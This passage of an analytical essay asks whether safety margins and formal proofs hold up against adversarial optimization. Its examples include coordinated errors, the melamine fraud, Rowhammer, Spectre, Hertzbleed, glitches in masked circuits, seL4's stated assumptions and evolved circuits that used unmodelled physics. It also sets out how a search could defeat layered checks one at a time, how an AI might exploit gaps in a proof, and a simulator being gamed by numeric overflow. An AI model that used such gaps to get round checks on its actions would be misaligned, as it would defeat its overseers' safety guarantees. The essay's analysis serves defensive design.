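A *noise margin* is the gap between a normal signal and one that would cause an error. Suppose a chip represents a zero by 0 volts, and the receiving circuit reads anything below 0.4 volts as a zero. A disturbance smaller than 0.4 volts then can't change the reading, whatever caused it. Whether the disturbances are independent matters only when engineers argue that they will stay below 0.4 volts because they come from many unrelated sources.

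A *safety factor* is spare strength, as when an engineer expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes and designs it for 20. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2024), designers size the parts of a structure to allow for uncertainty in both the loads and the strength of the material. Engineers who choose a factor from experience usually assume that the heaviest load will seldom fall on the weakest beam, but someone who decides where each beam goes can put the weakest one under the heaviest load.

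### A million small errors

Suppose a machine's output depends on the sum of a million small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum (its typical distance from the average) is

√1,000,000 = 1,000

An engineer who builds the machine to tolerate a total error of 5,000 has a margin of five standard deviations, which random errors almost never exceed. But someone might be able to set a few of the errors to +1 while the rest stay random.

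| Errors that someone sets | Expected total | Chance of reaching 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 2,000 | 1 in 750 |
| 3,000 (0.3%) | 3,000 | 2.3% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 | Over 99.9999% |

The total of many independent random errors grows with the square root of their number, but the total of coordinated errors grows in proportion to their number. With a billion errors of equal size, a margin of five standard deviations would equal about 158,000 errors, so an adversary could use it up by coordinating only 0.016% of them. Adding parts therefore helps against an adversary who has to tamper with each one separately, but not against one who can alter a fixed share of them at once.

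A common cause can do the same damage without an adversary. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.0001, the standard deviation rises from 1,000 to about 10,000, twice the margin. Nobody would notice a correlation that weak by looking at any two of the errors.

The engineer can correct the margin by finding out how many errors someone could set. If the limit is 1%, a margin of 15,000 is enough, with 10,000 for the errors that someone sets and 5,000, or five standard deviations, for the rest. That is three times the original margin, and the machine may still be worth building. If there is no known limit, the only safe margin is a million, 200 times the original, and the machine probably isn't worth building.

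### Redundant parts

Engineers often install a second part in case the first fails. As with the tank's screening test and relief valve, the chance that both parts fail is the product of their failure rates only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects objects by laser, camera and radar. Thick fog could impair the laser and the camera at the same time.

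Their other example is a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. The assumption that the models fail independently is harder to defend there, because an attacker can look for an input that fools all of them.

Even independent checks can be weak against a deliberate search. Suppose three such checks each miss one bad input in 100, so a random bad input gets past all three about once in a million times. A searcher who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about a million tries. But a searcher who can see which checks an input passed, and can change what one check measures without affecting the others, can defeat them one at a time, in about 100 tries each, or 300 in all.

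### Designs tuned to the expected trouble

Optimizing a design can make it fragile. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* shows this with a model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. If trees are planted densely at random, nearly the whole forest burns. If a designer places firebreaks to suit where sparks usually land, more than 90% of the grid can hold trees that survive an average fire.

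The designer puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken blocks where they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of sparks land among plots of 10 trees and 1% land in a single block of 500. The average fire burns about 15 trees, but someone who can choose where the spark lands will burn 500. The design is also very sensitive to mistakes, since one stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle describe the common remedy of accepting a somewhat lower yield for more protection.

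They stress that the model does not represent any real forest, but they give a physical example of the same effect. Water can flow through a straight, smooth pipe without turbulence at about a hundred times the speed at which it becomes turbulent in a rough, twisting one. The smooth pipe carries much more water for the same drop in pressure, but its flow is extremely sensitive to slight roughness, vibration or traces of certain polymers. So an optimizer that improves a pipe can make its flow depend on microscopic details that the engineers' model could safely ignore before.

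### A bridge that follows every rule

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro used the world's roughly five million bridges to argue that engineering models can be reliable for long periods. Engineers know how their materials behave and where their equations apply. Omohundro proposed writing their design rules in Lean, so that an AI could supply a proof that its bridge follows them.

A commenter replied that the rules are "absolutely not robust to adversarial optimization". They usually work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule but is weak where the rules fail to ensure strength. The commenter thought they could do this easily, and doubted that the rules are precise enough for anyone to prove that a design follows them.

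Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He argued that a proof that a bridge follows the rules would still be useful, because anyone could check it without trusting the engineer. To protect against adversaries, he would specify a class of adversary and prove that no action available to that class can make the system unsafe.

One method Omohundro suggested is *branch and bound*, which divides the possible actions into regions and rules out a whole region at a time. Suppose an adversary can set the tank's feed anywhere from zero to full, and its coolant anywhere from half to full flow. At 80 °C, full feed releases 40 kilowatts of heat and full coolant flow removes 60, and each figure changes in proportion to its setting.

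1. Over the whole range, the worst case is 40 kilowatts released and 30 removed, so the verifier cannot call the range safe and splits it.
2. With the coolant above three-quarters flow, the worst case is 40 released and 45 removed. Every action in this region is safe.
3. With the coolant below three-quarters flow and the feed below half, the worst case is 20 released and 30 removed. This region is safe too.
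4. The remaining region contains a real danger, a full feed with the coolant at half flow.

The engineer could fit a stop that keeps the coolant above 70% of full flow. The jacket would then always remove at least 42 kilowatts of heat, and it would never need to remove more than 40. The verifier could therefore approve the whole range in one step, without checking infinitely many actions one by one.

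This answers the commenter's saboteur well, who exploited the difference between a bridge that obeys the rules and one that stays up. If the proof has to cover the bridge's strength under every permitted load, a design can't pass just by meeting a checklist. But the proof still depends on its model and on the stated class of adversary, and a contaminant that doubled the tank's heat would defeat the 70% stop.

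Some engineers already design against specified attacks. *Bridges*, a chapter in an American Society of Civil Engineers manual, describes how designers establish a "Design Basis Threat", the attack that a bridge must withstand. They typically apply protective measures only to iconic or high-value bridges, presumably because of the cost. Engineers can also change design standards to resist attack. Sharif (2024) uses optimization to look for minor changes to standard traffic signs that make it harder for an attacker to fool the AI systems that recognise them.

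### The melamine milk scandal

In 2008 a protein test that worked well on unadulterated milk failed on milk that people had altered to pass it. The usual tests for protein measure nitrogen. Laboratories multiply the result by a fixed factor, often 6.25, assuming that nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is 67% nitrogen. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) report in *The Melamine Incident* that people at milk-collecting stations in China had added melamine to diluted milk to raise its apparent protein content.

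The milk went into infant formula, and the melamine in it caused kidney stones and kidney failure in children. By 1 December 2008, China's health ministry had counted 294,000 cases among 22.4 million children screened. Doctors had admitted 51,900 of the affected children to hospital, and six had died. Gossner and colleagues think the true number was probably higher, because many children with stones had no symptoms.

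A safety measure had helped create the incentive to cheat. *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council, reports that 13 babies died in a 2004 scandal over formula made from starch and sugar. China responded with strict nutrition requirements. Protein was expensive, so producers looked for cheaper ways to appear to comply.

The producers meant to cheat the protein test, but they may not have meant to hurt anyone. IRGC reports that many in the industry believed melamine was essentially harmless, since producers had used it in animal feed for years. The harm came from a reaction that the protein test did not measure. Melamine combines with uric acid to form stones, and infants have more uric acid than adults do.

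Laboratories could have checked the assumption that failed. *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* describes two batches of animal feed with as much nitrogen as their labels implied. When the laboratory measured amino acids, the building blocks of protein, the amounts were far too low, which exposed the fraud. An amino-acid test can reveal any cheap source of nitrogen, including those that screening for melamine would miss.

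The scandal is strong evidence that an approximation can be accurate for natural variation and still fail once people profit from its errors. But it is a single case that became famous because the test failed, so we can't infer from it how many other tests have withstood similar pressure.

### Guarantees against every disturbance of a stated size

*Robust control* is the best evidence that approximations can survive a search for failures. A feedback controller measures a machine and corrects its behaviour, but engineers design the controller for a model, and the real machine may respond more strongly or later than the model predicts. Robust control's guarantees hold for every such error up to a stated size, including the worst one.

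Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, explain one way to calculate that size. They combine both kinds of error in a single complex number, f. Its magnitude is how many times more strongly the machine responds than the model predicts, and its angle is the delay as a part of a 360-degree cycle. If the model is right, f = 1. The system reaches the edge of instability if, at some frequency,

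1 + f · L = 0

Here L is the combined response of the controller and the modelled machine at that frequency. The engineer finds the smallest error that solves this equation at any frequency. All smaller errors are safe, even if an adversary chooses them, because the engineer has in effect already done the adversary's search. (The theorem covers errors that stay the same over time, so an adversary who could keep changing the machine's response would call for a stronger one.)

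In one of Seiler and colleagues' examples, the machine can respond up to 3.6 times as strongly as the model predicts, or up to 29 degrees late, before the system becomes unstable. But those limits apply to one error at a time. A response that is both 23% too strong and 23 degrees late brings the system to the edge of instability. Their method finds this combination and guarantees stability for all smaller ones.

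The guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than the stated size, though the system may still be fine. In the same example, a response twice as strong as predicted with no extra delay lies outside the guaranteed set but causes no instability. An adversary would look for an error outside the set that does cause instability.

Seiler and colleagues also give evidence for the bridge commenter's view. Engineers traditionally checked the two kinds of error separately, which can miss the effect of both occurring together. That worked when people designed controllers mostly by drawing graphs, because those simple controllers had too few adjustable parts for this weakness to matter. Automated optimization can improve both traditional margins while making the system more fragile to combined errors. So a rule that worked for human designers can fail under a search with no hostile intent. But engineers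 could fix this with a better test, as Omohundro would hope.

The guarantee also requires knowing how large the model's errors can be. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives, which match a simple model well at low frequencies but poorly at high ones. Such measurements give a fair idea of how ordinary drives vary, but they are weaker evidence about a drive whose parts an optimizer has chosen.

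*Adaptive controllers*, which adjust their own settings to reduce their errors, can become unstable despite a correct proof of stability if the proof's assumptions are false. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several kinds were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assumed knowledge of the machine's dynamics that nobody has in practice, because every real machine has fast motions that the model omits. A small, persistent disturbance, such as the hum from mains electricity, could make the controller keep strengthening its response until it set off those fast motions and the system became unstable. Nobody had to search for such a disturbance, because the controller caused the instability itself by trying to reduce its errors.

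*Robust Adaptive Control* (Hussain, 2019) gives a remedy for a class of linear systems whose full state can be measured. It limits how far the controller can adjust itself and calculates how much unmodelled motion the system can then tolerate from any starting condition. This result came more than 30 years after the problem became known.

Such margins come from a model, so *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) recommends also watching the real system for signs that it is becoming less stable, though these signs can appear too late, as with the tank.

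### What would settle the question

The claim about the bridge is testable, but neither side in the exchange offered a test. Researchers could give a strong optimizer a set of design rules and ask for bridges that pass them but collapse under ordinary loads in a much more detailed simulation. They could then measure how the number of failures grows as the optimizer searches more designs. Finally, they could replace the rules with a proof against a stated class of adversary and repeat the search.

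The result would favour Omohundro if the optimizer then found no failures and the bridges needed only a little more steel. It would favour the commenter if, after every improvement to the model, the optimizer found failures caused by another effect the model leaves out, or if the necessary margins made the bridges too expensive. Researchers would also have to build and load some of the designs, including ones that passed, because the detailed simulation also leaves things out.

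For any particular machine, the most useful evidence would show a limit on how many of the small disturbances the AI can control. In the example of a million errors, good evidence that the AI can set no more than 1% of them would justify a margin of 15,000. A long record of totals below 5,000 would not justify that margin if nobody was trying to set the errors during that time.

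## Evidence from computer hardware: physical effects beneath verified logic

Computer hardware has the longest record of attempts to defeat proofs by exploiting physical effects the proofs leave out. Engineers can specify exactly what a chip's logic should do, and attackers have spent decades looking for ways to make the chip do something else. Computers are also built in the isolated layers that Omohundro recommends, so their history shows how safe it is to reason about one layer without considering the layer beneath it.

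### Rowhammer

Proofs about software usually assume that accessing one memory address has no unintended effect on data stored at another. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) calls this property memory isolation.

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and because the charge leaks, the chip refreshes every row about every 64 milliseconds. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, the electrical disturbance makes cells in nearby rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits flip. The logical model of memory includes addresses but not the physical distances between cells, so it can't represent one row disturbing its neighbour.

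Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and produced bit flips in 110 of them, or 85%. Every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable, because smaller cells are harder to isolate from each other. The flips occur in predictable places, so an attacker can use them. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, consider this problem perhaps the first case in which a circuit-level failure caused a widespread security vulnerability.

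The 2014 paper also proposed a repair. Each time the chip closes a row, it refreshes one of the two adjacent rows with a small probability p. The chance that a given row goes through N disturbances without a refresh is then

(1 − p/2)ᴺ

If a bit flips after 50,000 disturbances and p = 0.001, an attempt has about a one in 70 billion chance of succeeding. This holds for every pattern of accesses, as long as the attacker can't predict the random choices.

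However, the bound depends on N, which has fallen as cells have shrunk. In tests published in 2020, some new chips needed less than a tenth as many accesses to flip a bit as the worst chips of 2014. If a bit flips after 10,000 disturbances, an attack's chance of success rises to about one in 150, unless the designers raise p fivefold. The bound also assumes that only adjacent rows matter, but in 2021 Google researchers showed that the disturbance can reach two rows away.

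Manufacturers mostly chose a different repair for the next generation of memory, DDR4. When the chip detected that a program was accessing a row suspiciously often, it refreshed the neighbouring rows. In 2020, researchers found access patterns that evaded this defence on 13 of 42 modules. A year later, a team at ETH Zurich used an automated search to find patterns that evaded it on all 40 modules they tested.

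The problem persists in DDR5, the next generation. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. Tripling the refresh rate stopped their attack but slowed the computer by about 8%.

Graphics processors, which run most AI models, are vulnerable too. Also in 2025, a University of Toronto team flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card and showed that a single flip could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits to repair flips. Engineers developed error correction mainly for random faults, which rarely hit the same small block of data twice. An attacker who flips several bits in one block can sometimes get past it, as researchers showed on server memory in 2018.

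In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro called the Rowhammer fixes so far "fairly hacky". He suggested that a full solution would need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use it to prove which access patterns are dangerous and to translate software into equivalent programs that avoid them. This would be much better than a list of known patterns. But the model would have to cover the weakest cell in every chip the factory makes, and measurements show that the weakest cells have kept getting weaker.

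### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor's manual defines what each instruction does to the values in registers and memory. To save time, the processor often starts on later instructions before it knows whether the program will need them. If the program doesn't need them, the processor discards the results, and according to the manual those instructions never ran.

In January 2018, several research teams revealed that the discarded work can load data into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and that the data stays there afterwards. Cached data takes less time to read, so another program can learn something about the discarded work by timing its own reads. The manual's model includes values but not durations, so it leaves out this leak.

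Meltdown affected mainly Intel processors, on which discarded instructions could read memory reserved for the operating system. Researchers extracted this memory at hundreds of kilobytes a second. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and made a victim program leak its secrets through instructions it would never normally run.

Operating-system makers fixed Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the address maps that ordinary programs use, and Intel fixed it in later chips. Spectre was harder to fix because processors would be much slower if they never ran instructions before knowing whether they were needed. Programmers added barriers where they knew secrets were at risk, but researchers kept finding new variants for years.

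Researchers also had to repair the model. They now write *leakage contracts*, which describe in software terms what a processor may reveal through side channels. A contract might state that an observer learns the address of every memory access, including accesses made during work the processor later discards. Programmers then prove that none of these addresses depends on a secret, and chip designers have to show that the chip reveals nothing beyond what the contract allows.

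*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing* (2025) describes a way to test, before a chip is made, whether its design obeys the contract. Tests on two open-source processors detected violations in BOOM, the more complex of the two. Other researchers have proved that particular processor circuits obey such contracts. They combined this with an analysis of a cryptographic program to obtain a single theorem that the program and circuit together keep the secret in every clock cycle.

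### Hertzbleed

Clock cycles are still not seconds. Cryptographers protect keys from timing leaks with *constant-time* code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the key. The code also avoids instructions whose duration depends on their data. Tools can prove that a program follows these rules. The time it takes is

t = n / f

where n is the number of clock cycles and f is the number of cycles per second. The rules are meant to keep n the same for every key. But f must not depend on the key either.

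Modern processors lower their clock speed when they would otherwise use too much power. Power use depends slightly on the data being processed, because switching a bit takes energy. A cryptographic key can therefore affect power use, which can change the clock speed and thus how long a computation takes. For example, a computation of 3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 3 gigahertz and about 3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 gigahertz.

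The researchers who discovered this in 2022 named it Hertzbleed. They recovered complete keys over a network from two constant-time implementations of an encryption method called SIKE. It took 36 hours with Cloudflare's version and 89 hours with Microsoft's. The programmers had followed the constant-time rules, so a proof that the code obeyed those rules would have been valid and would not have prevented the leak. (Weeks later, two cryptographers broke SIKE itself by mathematics alone.)

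Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their code to reject the inputs that caused the revealing differences in power use. Holding the clock speed constant would have been a more general fix, but it would have made computers slower. Intel and AMD did not change their chips and pointed developers to existing defences against power measurement.

Cryptographers had known for more than 20 years that power use can reveal keys, but many left it out of their models for servers because an attacker usually needed equipment next to the machine. That assumption about access failed when the hardware gained a feature for managing heat, which had nothing to do with cryptography. The feature turned differences in power use into differences in time, which anyone on the network could measure.

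### Masked circuits

*Masking* is one of the defences against power measurement. The circuit splits each secret bit b into two random shares, b₀ and b₁, such that

b = b₀ ⊕ b₁

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever b is. The circuit computes with the shares without ever combining them.

In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner introduced the *probing model* so that designers could prove circuits secure against an adversary who can read the values on any d wires. A circuit is secure if the joint distribution of those d values is the same for all secrets.

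Suppose d = 1, and the circuit has to multiply two secret bits, a and b. It uses a fresh random bit r and produces two shares of the answer:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The two r's cancel, so c₀ ⊕ c₁ = ab. Each wire on its own has the same distribution whatever a and b are, so the circuit passes.

In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times. If r arrives last and its wire starts at 0, the wire for c₁ briefly carries

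a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ = a₁b

This temporary value is always 0 when b is 0, but is 1 half the time when b is 1. The wire therefore switches more often when b is 1, and every switch uses power. Engineers call such temporary values *glitches*. The probing model gives each wire only its final value, so it leaves glitches out.

Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald had a chip made with one unmasked and two masked versions of AES, the standard encryption method. In 2005 they reported measurements showing that the masked versions leaked too, because of glitches.

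In 2018, Faust and colleagues set out the general form of a model with a stronger adversary. In this model, a probe on a wire reveals every input that could affect it, back to the last *register*, a component that holds a value steady until the next tick of the clock. A probe on c₁ therefore reveals both b₀ and b₁, and the circuit above fails. Putting a register after (a₁b₀ ⊕ r), and another at the matching point in the other half, fixes this. The probe then reveals only a₁, b₁ and the settled value of a₁b₀ ⊕ r. Since r is random, these three bits reveal nothing about a or b.

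This is an overapproximation, like the band around the tank's heat release. The designer doesn't have to know how long any signal takes, because the model allows every possible glitch. The resulting circuit needs extra registers and random bits, and has an added delay of one clock cycle.

The model can still omit other effects. Experiments published in 2018 showed that shares can influence each other electrically when their circuits are close together, and that this can make masked designs leak. Faust and colleagues' framework can include this coupling by letting a probe also read neighbouring wires, but someone must decide how many neighbours are enough.

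### What the seL4 proofs assume

A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel with unusually thorough proofs. They show that its C code behaves exactly as specified, and for some versions they extend down to the machine code. Further proofs show that a program cannot change another program's data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without authorization. The company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

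According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional defect in its approximately 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code or assumption that the proofs depended on, including assumptions about hardware.

They publish those assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are as follows.

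| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour |
| Other devices | Devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave |
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines (on Arm) are correct |
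| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel into a correct starting state |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores, but not information that leaks through timing. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the team then worked, gave the same warning in its slides presenting the first version of the proof, almost five years before Spectre became public.

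This is good evidence that writing a proof helps people find out what they are assuming. The first line of the table, "The hardware behaves as the model predicts", is much less useful as a warning. It covers Rowhammer, but it would not have led a reader in 2010 to suspect that reading one row of memory could change another.

Later work aims to remove the exception for timing. In 2019, seL4 researchers described *time protection*, in which the kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache. If the kernel can't divide a hardware component, it clears that component before another group uses it. It also makes every switch between groups take a fixed amount of time.

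Proving that an operating system prevents secrets from leaking between groups of programs through timing doesn't require knowing how long each instruction takes. The proof can treat that time as any function of a program's own data and the parts of the hardware that the program can affect or observe, provided that other groups' secrets cannot influence those parts. In 2023, researchers proved a version of this for a general model of an operating system, as a step towards proving it for seL4 itself. The operating system also needs a way to clear the processor's hidden state, and many processors provide no way to clear all of it. Researchers added an instruction for this to an open-source processor. If clock speed depended on the power use of all programs, it would be another shared component, and the designers would have to include it in the model or fix the speed.

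### The 2026 proofs for software libraries

seL4 took about 20 person-years to verify. AI has since made such proofs far cheaper. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain that each proof concerns a test program built from a library. It shows that the program finishes normally, with no memory errors, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

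These proofs extend only down to machine code. Below that, they assume a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of a single-threaded Linux program. This model takes the place of the real machine's circuits, memory cells, voltages and temperatures. The technology news site OpenNET (2026) notes that the proofs do not cover anomalous behaviour of real hardware. A bit flipped by Rowhammer could therefore crash a program that has a correct proof. The proofs also do not guarantee secrecy, so they do not cover Spectre or Hertzbleed.

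Other recent proofs rest on similar foundations. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified a small teaching kernel called xv6. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard model of the RISC-V processor. The last of these is encouraging for proponents of verification, since writing the proof helped to correct the processor model it relied on.

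Sometimes the gap is in software rather than in physical effects. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, found during tests of a verified compression program. Lim and colleagues describe a library whose test program opens some data, reads from it once and closes it. One can prove that the test program never fails, yet an ordinary user who reads twice can make the library read past the end of its memory.

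A proof can also allow for faulty hardware. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built a system for proving programs correct when instructions may fail in specified ways. For example, an engineer could use it to prove that a program stays correct if any single bit flips. That proof would hold whatever caused the flip, but it would not cover an attacker who could flip two bits.

### Is it enough to repair a model after it fails?

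Critics can read this history as a series of proofs bypassed through physical effects that the models left out. After programmers made the number of clock cycles constant, attackers could still recover the key from differences in the length of a cycle. Designers who had dealt with glitches then had to deal with coupling. Proponents can answer that researchers identified each missing effect, added it to a model and proved new designs secure against it. seL4's record also suggests that attackers have to exploit something the proof doesn't cover.

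Defences against known patterns, such as the one in DDR4 memory, failed as soon as someone searched harder for new ones. Random refresh and the glitch model allow for everything an effect could do within a stated limit, but they can fail if that limit is wrong, for example if a disturbance reaches more rows than assumed. This supports the first reply, that a model can be sound without being exact, but someone still has to measure the limit and keep measuring it as the hardware changes.

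Hardware may be an unusually hard test because attackers can often run their own programs on the target machine and make millions of attempts a second, which isn't possible with a structure such as a bridge. It is also easier in one respect, because engineers designed its layers to be separate and can buy identical copies to experiment on. Chemistry and biology offer less of both advantages.

These effects took years to discover, which is bad news for anyone who relies on repair. The oldest vulnerable module that Kim and colleagues found dated from 2010, four years before they published. Meltdown potentially affected widely used Intel processors going back to 1995, about 23 years before the flaw was reported. Few people were looking for this kind of flaw for most of that time, and AI may now find such flaws much faster, but it can help attackers do so as well as defenders.

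People could learn from these failures after they happened because they could replace the memory, update the software and issue new keys. When the first failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, such as an explosion, repair is good enough only if that failure happens on a test bench, as it did with the masked AES chip. Meltdown shows that even with millions of machines available for testing, nobody may find the problem in time.

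Designers who can't wait for physical effects to be discovered can sometimes remove the attacker's access. Suppose the tank's coolant controller runs on its own computer, and the AI can only send it one of ten valve settings, once a minute. The AI then can't run a program there that accesses memory thousands of times between refreshes, so the proof of the controller no longer depends on how well the memory resists Rowhammer. Random faults can still occur, but error correction is a good defence against them.

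## Evidence from automated design: circuits that used unmodelled physics

The attackers who got around the defences against Rowhammer were looking for weaknesses. But an automated search whose only goal is to make a circuit work can also end up using physics that its designers did not model.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a computer program to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid.

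The program was a *genetic algorithm*, a search loosely based on natural selection.

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output voltage. The more the average voltage differed between the two tones, the higher the score.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random. Then it returned to step 2.

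After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials on the chip, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed. Many people had thought this impossible, because the circuit had no clock or other timing component. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, and even the faster tone takes more than 20,000 times as long to complete one cycle.

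In the digital model of the chip, a cell's output is always 0 or 1. A real cell is a group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and it behaves like the model only if designers follow certain rules, such as giving signals time to settle. Thompson imposed no such rules. Some of the intermediate circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

Thompson fixed cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells the circuit needed, and found that it needed only 32. Some of these had no connections through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which is in the digital model.

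In later tests, nothing in the circuit seemed to change while the input was high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output responded correctly to how long it had been high. The cause may have been stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge, but the tests did not establish this. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked. Even without a full explanation, the tests showed that the feedback loops reset every time the input went high, so the circuit was unlikely to start misbehaving after months of normal operation.

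### Other temperatures and other chips

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a well-known collection of such stories, says that Thompson's circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson himself reported a weaker dependence on temperature. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which the search took place. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered briefly to the wrong value.

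Moving the circuit to a different part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on a different chip of the same type.

A newer experiment found much greater sensitivity to the individual chip and its temperature. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a genetic algorithm to produce a circuit on a modern chip that emits pulses at a chosen rate. They then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. An oscillator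 the team designed by hand varied in frequency by only about 6% across four chips.

This fragility would itself be dangerous in a safety device. If such a circuit ran the tank's alarm, it could pass every test in summer and fail on a cold night. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would rule out circuits that rely on the quirks of one chip. But a circuit could still rely on an unmodelled effect that all the chips share, and it would work more reliably than one that relies on a single chip.

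These results are compatible with Omohundro's proposal to build machines in isolated layers. Thompson explains that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not work out what it would do. A verifier that enforced the usual digital design rules would have rejected Thompson's circuit for its unclocked feedback loops. But the experiment shows that a search will readily use the lower layer if nobody enforces those rules and circuits are scored on the real chip.

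### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that used physics from outside its hardware. Layzell had built a board on which a genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, without the capacitors that normally provide the timing. Random transistor circuits rarely oscillate, so Layzell also gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

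Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some other circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that the circuit needed to work as a receiver.

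Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because they used the measuring instrument as part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the programmer would have had to decide in advance that radio waves from the computers were relevant. The same is true of a world model that leaves out radio waves.

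The radio resulted partly from a badly chosen score, which rewarded strong signals whatever their source. Thompson's circuit is clearer evidence, because it did exactly what Thompson wanted and still relied on effects that the digital model left out.

Both experiments favoured such effects unusually strongly, though. Thompson provided no clock and Layzell provided no capacitors, so the searches could not use the ordinary solutions. Even so, *Evolution in Materio* reports that only some attempts to evolve a similar tone detector in a physical material worked.

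The experiments also provide little evidence that plans using unmodelled effects tend to hurt anyone, though they support the claim that such effects can raise a score. We also can't simply extrapolate to stronger optimizers, because a stronger search could find subtler effects or an ordinary design that works better and doesn't depend on nearby equipment such as a soldering iron.

### Errors in a simulator

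Many of the best-known stories about automated searches that find solutions their designers didn't intend involve the opposite mismatch, where an effect exists in the model but not in reality. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search almost immediately found near-perfect solutions. They applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

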